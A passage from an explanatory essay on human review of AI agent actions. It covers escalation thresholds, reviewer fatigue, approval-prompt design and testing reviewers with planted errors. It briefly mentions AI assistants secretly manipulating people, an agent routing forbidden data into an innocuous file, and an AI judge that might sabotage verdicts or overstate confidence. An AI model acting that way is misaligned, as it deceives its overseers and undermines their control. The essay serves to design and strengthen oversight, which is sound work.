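The two limits are equal when h is 21%. Asking a human is never worthwhile at the testers' 13.6%, or even at the 17% they reached early in a session. In both cases the judge should decide alone, using the same 4.8% cut-off as when no human is available.

The upper limit falls quickly even for a good reviewer. In the disk-space case, where p is 40%, the person has to catch more than 95% of bad commands for asking to be better on average than blocking. The programmer can probably do that if they read the question, since they know whether they want the old accounts. Asking a security officer who catches 80% of bad commands would lead to a worse outcome on average than blocking the deletion.

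Reviewers also refuse a share g of harmless commands. Asking them can be worthwhile only if h − g is more than 21 percentage points. A reviewer who stops 60% of bad commands but also refuses 45% of harmless ones wouldn't meet that threshold, because the difference is only 15 points.

A person who approves commands by reflex spends much less than a minute on each. If a question takes only ten seconds, the limit falls from 21% to 3.5%, and the testers' 13.6% would be enough for commands with a risk between about 1.2% and 5.3%. But asking could save at most about half a minute per question. A developer would usually gain more by getting the reviewer to catch more of the bad commands.

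### Fewer questions with better evidence

Sending a person fewer cases might make them more careful with each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one, down to a minimum reliability of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when the system sent only 64% of the actions, even though it let some dangerous ones run without review. The figures depend on an invented fatigue curve, so a developer can't use them to decide how many cases to send. They illustrate how extra escalations can make a system less safe, because each routine question uses attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous command.

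The system also has to choose cases that suit the reviewer. Xu and colleagues found that when AI assistants were secretly trying to manipulate people, human raters were better at noticing social pressure, such as a tutor steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI rater was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links. A confidence score alone wouldn't capture this difference, so a developer could also use the type of problem to decide who should check a case. This would need testing on new cases because the number of disagreements was small.

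A person's judgment also depends on what they are shown. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv", then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the prompt doesn't show that the file contains data the user had said not to share.

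Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The interface that performed best quoted the user's original instruction, showed where the file came from and stated what sending it would do. It linked that statement to the supporting records but left the verdict to the volunteer.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference | Median time |
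|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 points | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 points | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 points | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 points | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it worked better than listing it in a log, but the difference could be due to chance. All four interfaces exceed the 21-point requirement, with times under a minute. Even with the best interface, if asking a person is assumed to take a full minute, it would be the best option only for commands with a risk of about 2% to 12%. Above that, the judge should block the command.

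These volunteers made only 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, so they had reason to stay alert. People would probably catch a smaller share over a long working day with few unsafe requests. The result also assumes that the software correctly identifies where the file came from. In a separate test, the monitoring system behind the interface detected 89.2% of violations, and a person can't assess a consequence that the system has missed.

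Together with Jain's results, this supports giving a reviewer evidence instead of the judge's verdict. In the disk-space case, the prompt could list the contents of "old_exports", show whether a backup exists and repeat the request to free up space, but it should leave out the judge's 60% confidence that the deletion is fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can undo an action, which would help people focus on the commands that matter most.

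People can still misuse good evidence once they have formed a view. Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's. That should reduce the AI's influence, but it may also make people defend their first answer.

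In a trivia tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams drawn from 23 experienced players answered first, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates and gave a final answer. Overall, teams with AI did better than either the teams or the AI alone. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion from the other AI 64.5% of the time. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding which was right.

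### Testing reviewers and choosing specialists

A developer needs to know how many bad cases its reviewers catch, but real bad cases may be too rare to measure this. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the cases. If a reviewer misses them, the employer can arrange a break, a change of task or more training. Planting errors also makes bad cases more common in the queue, which may keep reviewers alert.

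The measurements take time to become useful. If a reviewer handles ten cases a day and one in twenty is planted, collecting 20 results takes 40 working days. A reviewer who catches ten of those 20 could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%. Combining results from several reviewers would give a better estimate for the whole system. The planted cases also have to be as subtle as real ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could misuse the results to monitor staff, and that reviewers may start working to improve their scores.

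Specialists should do better than these experiments' lay raters on questions that require specialist knowledge. Xu and colleagues say their results could be very different with experts, and even general raters improved with practice in Jain's study. But specialists are expensive, so a developer may prefer to use them before deployment. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a method in which experts judge selected outputs in advance, and the developer uses their verdicts to decide which later outputs the system can release without review.

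Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work they check. This is difficult with coding agents. The programmer knows the folder but wants the task finished, while an independent security officer has less reason to approve the action but knows less about the folder. A company could ask the programmer what they intended and have the officer check whether the action is safe.

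### When the decision belongs to a person

So far, the person's job has been to get the right answer. If a judge can tell more reliably than a person whether "old_exports" has a backup, there is little reason to prefer the person's answer. But when the judge is unsure what the programmer wants, the programmer's decision is part of what makes an answer right.

Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary partly for this reason. They describe human preferences as an area where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. A reader disputes this in a comment on a related forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. The commenter points out that people give different answers in different contexts and may disagree with their earlier answers when they reconsider them. A sufficiently capable AI might also predict what people would want in situations they have never faced.

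The objection is convincing about accuracy, but predicting that someone would agree isn't the same as having their permission. A tired programmer can approve a deletion they would oppose if they understood it, and a judge's prediction might match their considered view better than their click does. Even if the judge is 95% sure that the programmer would give up the old accounts, the programmer may still be entitled to decide, especially if nobody can reverse the deletion.

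The cost rule can leave out the programmer's loss of control. It treats a question as a lost minute and a correct guess as a complete success, even if the programmer would have wanted a say. A developer could add the loss of control as an extra penalty, but it may be simpler to reserve certain decisions for people regardless of the judge's confidence. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the results of its tester study.

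Another reason to keep people involved, according to Jain and colleagues, is that an advanced AI judge might deliberately sabotage its verdicts. People can do that too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against it. A dishonest judge could also report high confidence, which is another reason to check a sample of confident verdicts.

A reflexive click isn't a meaningful decision. Nor has a user who approves sending "report.csv" to an auditor agreed to share the invoice data in it if the prompt didn't show that the data was there. The developer should compare people's answers to factual questions with what turned out to be true. When people are asked for permission, the developer should instead check whether they understood what they were agreeing to, for example by asking a sample of users afterwards what they thought the command would do.
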